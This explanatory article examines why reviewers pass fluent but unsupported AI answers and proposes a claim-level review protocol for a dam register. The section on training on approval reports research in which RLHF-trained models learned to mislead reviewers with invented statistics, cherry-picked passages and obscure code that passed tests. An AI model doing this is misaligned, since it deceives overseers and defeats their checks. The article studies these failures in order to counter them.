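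## Why reviewers pass fluent answers that lack support

People who vote for a long, unsupported answer may just prefer it, but reviewers asked to find errors also miss many of them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models, then checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of the texts, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they missed about four out of five texts with factual errors.

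The crowdworkers and researchers also checked whether each text misrepresented the request, which for a summary includes the article itself. This is the closest the study comes to measuring support. The crowdworkers marked such errors in 5.0% of texts and the researchers in 15.2%, even though the crowdworkers could see the article on the page. The models are old, so their error rates are out of date, but reviewers could still miss errors like these.

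### The source is closed

A reviewer who can't see the records can judge only whether a claim sounds right. The two LLM judges that praised a wrong answer about a missing wiki page couldn't see the records, and some instructions put human reviewers in the same position.

DeepMind's GopherCite answered questions with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) compared its answers with popular Reddit answers that contained links. Raters were told not to open any of the linked pages, though they could guess from a page's title or address how reliable it was. The instructions also included the rule "Convincing answers are better", and raters were not asked whether the sources supported the answer. They preferred GopherCite's answers 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure measures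 style and persuasiveness, since a false claim with a respectable-looking link could do as well as a true one.

Menick and colleagues used these instructions only for the Reddit comparison. Their main evaluation had a separate support check, in which raters saw the answer and the quotation in separate boxes. Raters marked an answer as supported only if the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's best versions gave answers that were both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation.

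That check is much better, but the raters saw only the quotation that GopherCite had picked. If an agent answered that Alder is in satisfactory condition and quoted D2, a rater could not know about the later rating in D1.

Citations may also make readers feel that they don't need to check the sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people got answers without citations, and others got one or five per answer. The citations were either relevant search results or random pages from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

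The paper's figures don't clearly support its conclusion that even random citations increase trust. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust and random ones added 0.13, an increase that could easily be chance. The gap between the two is also hard to explain, because both kinds appeared as a number in brackets and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, probably too few to produce the whole gap. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, so some of the gap may come from who was in each group.

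The firmer result is that people trusted cited answers more but rarely looked at the citations. This fits the votes on Search Arena, where users favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones.

### Checking takes time

Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers earned 60 pence for each pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, the worker had to read the request and both texts and check each text for several kinds of error, so few workers could have looked up many facts.

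Opening the source doesn't help reviewers much if they don't have time to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave reviewers a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. Reviewers had three minutes to choose an answer and earned twice as much if they chose correctly. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around fifteen minutes to read. Even before the model went through the RLHF training the study tested, reviewers accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers.

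The people who set the correct answers worked without a time limit. This suggests that time matters, although the study didn't compare reviewers with and without a limit. For a dam register, a team can save reviewers much of the time by showing them the relevant record, which is usually a few lines long.

### Confident wording and exact figures

Hosking and colleagues also tested the effect of tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

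| Instruction on tone | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 300 texts in total, so each of their percentages comes from roughly 50 to 60 texts. They also knew what they were testing and could recognise the tone. But these problems are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 2.2% and 24.6%.

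The cautious texts were also shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, which may explain their lower error rate. But their length doesn't explain why the crowdworkers marked more errors in them than in the ordinary texts. The crowdworkers seem to have treated hesitation as a sign of error. A reviewer who does the same with answers about dams would doubt the supported answer "Alder's seepage may need repair" and accept the unsupported answer "Alder's seepage needs repair".

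Exact figures can also persuade reviewers to pass an unsupported answer. In Wen and colleagues' study, one model's argument for a wrong answer about open-access publishing included invented statistics on the economic benefits of open access. A reviewer agreed with the answer, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". C4 is persuasive in the same way, because "1962" looks like something the agent must have looked up.

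### Training on approval

A model trained on reviewers' approval can learn to exploit these weaknesses. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly.

Wen and colleagues measured how this affects reviewers. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about passages and one to write programs, and had people review output from before and after training. For the questions, they tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the reviewers checked code.

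| Reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests (programs) | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. With the first reward, reviewers ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

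The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. They also picked passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even a reviewer who checked the quotation. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a reviewer wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct instead. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the problem comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

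The models had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old, so these percentages don't describe current models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes may also be more convincing, and this experiment can't show which effect matters more today. Training on reviewers' approval still creates the same incentive, though. If reviewers approve "needs repair" more often than "may need repair", the agent will learn to write C3.

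### One grade for the whole answer

A reviewer may notice an unsupported claim and still give the answer a high grade. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark ten kinds of error and another group give each text an overall score from 1 to 5. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller effects, so a high overall score doesn't rule out either.

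A reviewer's overall impression of a text can also affect how many errors they mark in it. As an attention check, the researchers included texts that a model had written for a different request. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the request doesn't affect whether a statement is true. They probably decided that the texts were bad and then expected them to be wrong. Reviewers may make the opposite assumption about a fluent answer, and after reading four good claims, expect the fifth to be good too.

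### Missing domain knowledge

Even a patient reviewer with the right document open will miss some errors. *Hallucination-Free?*, a careful expert review, found many of them. Researchers from Stanford and Yale wrote or collected 202 legal questions and publicly registered them before the test. In spring 2024 they put the questions to three commercial research tools and graded every response by hand.

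Graders first marked each response as correct, incorrect (it contained something false) or a refusal (it gave no relevant answer). They then marked only the correct responses as grounded, misgrounded (the citations don't support the main points) or ungrounded (there are no citations). The published rates count incorrect and misgrounded responses as "hallucinated", and refusals and ungrounded responses as "incomplete".

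| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when working without a legal database, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to include something false.

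Under these rules, an answer consisting only of C4 would count as incomplete if it had no citation, but as hallucinated if it cited D1. That distinction is sensible, because the citation adds a false claim about what D1 contains. But incorrect responses weren't graded for grounding, so the combined rates don't show how often the tools' citations failed overall.

Many of the errors would have passed a simple comparison with the source. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a court decision that discusses the law, but the court struck the law down in that decision. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised users' rights to the digital content they created in the game *Second Life*. The words are in the court's opinion, but they describe what the game's owner had announced. A reviewer has to be able to tell a court's ruling from its account of the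 facts.

Experts don't always agree either. A fourth expert graded 48 responses without seeing the original grades, and the final labels matched for 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for such difficult material, but about one response in seven still received two different labels.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns both, objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching statutes and court decisions. The Stanford team replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool, as reported in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the researchers added the tool. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice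 as often.

Thomson Reuters responded that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each result and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. That procedure is sound, but the company's post doesn't include the questions or the grading rules, so readers can't compare the 90% with the study's 42%.

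The objection about the questions is partly right. The researchers chose hard ones, including 70 about recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, so the hallucination rates they found don't describe everyday use. But trick questions can't explain the poor results, because the tools did best on the 22 questions with a false premise and still hallucinated often on general research questions, such as those from bar exams.

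LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the Stanford study found, and that Lexis+ AI delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A link shows that the cited document exists, not that it supports the claim. The researchers point out that by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would never hallucinate. A week later, LexisNexis used the same study to promote Lexis+ AI over Ask Practical Law AI in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024).

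Dahn (2024), writing for Thomson Reuters in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argues that "errors" is a better word than "hallucinations", which many people take to mean only made-up content. This is a fair point, and counting false statements and unsupportive citations separately would have avoided much of the dispute.

The rates are also out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of its system in late April 2024, around the time the researchers finished testing the old one. Princeton CITP's more recent *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that models are getting better at checking legal citations but still make mistakes. It did not test these commercial tools.

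### A review protocol

A team can remove most of these causes by changing what reviewers see and what it asks them:

1. Split the answers into claims, keeping words such as "may", and mix claims from different agents together without the agents' names.
2. Show each claim beside the full record it cites, with the other retrieved records available.
3. Have the reviewer copy the words that support the claim before choosing a verdict, and set no time limit.
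4. Add some claims with planted errors, and count how many the reviewers miss.
5. Have someone else rate the usefulness of the whole answer, without seeing the verdicts.

Reviewing claims one at a time keeps an otherwise good answer from making a bad claim seem credible. Hiding agents' names keeps their reputations from having the same effect. The reviewer also needs the full source record, because a quotation chosen by the agent may leave out something important, as with GopherCite.

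C3 and C4 need different kinds of help:

| | C3: Alder's seepage needs repair | C4: Alder dates from 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | D1, with the note "repair may be needed" | D1, D2, D3 and a list of the register's fields |
| Supporting words the reviewer can copy | None that go as far as the claim | None |
| Likely mistake | Overlooking "may" | Passing the claim because the date is right |
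| Correct verdict | Unsupported: stronger than the record | Unsupported: not in the register |

A dam engineer is more likely than a layperson to see why "may" matters in C3. But the same expertise can be a disadvantage with C4, because an engineer who knows that Alder dates from 1962 may pass the claim from memory. Requiring the reviewer to copy the supporting words should prevent this. The list of fields also lets the reviewer confirm, without reading every record, that the register has no field for a construction year.

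Ordinary attention checks can't replace planted errors. In the experiment with overall scores, annotators rated the text written for the wrong request below the other text more than 97% of the time, but people recruited in the same way missed most of the factual errors in the experiment on tone. The planted errors therefore have to resemble the agent's real errors. For C3, the team can delete "may" from a supported claim. For C4, it can add a *true* fact that the register doesn't contain, since a false one wouldn't test whether reviewers pass things they already know.

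Suppose a team plants 30 overstatements and 30 outside facts among 540 real claims. Reviewers catch 15 of the planted overstatements (50%) and 27 of the planted outside facts (90%). Among the real claims, they find 10 overstatements and 9 outside facts, and a second reviewer confirms all 19. Dividing by the catch rates gives about 20 overstatements (10 / 0.5) and 10 outside facts (9 / 0.9). The estimated error rate is therefore 30/540, or 5.6%, instead of the 3.5% that the reviewers found.

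The estimate is rough. With only 30 planted overstatements, the true miss rate could be from about 33% to 67%, which would mean 15 to 30 overstatements among the real claims. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may also look harder than usual, so the miss rate in everyday reviewing is probably higher. The team should remove the planted claims before using the reviewed answers for anything else, especially training.

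A separate reviewer should judge usefulness, because a person's judgements of usefulness and support affect each other. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so a reviewer who has just rejected C3 might mark the whole answer as less useful. A reviewer who liked the answer might also let C3 pass.
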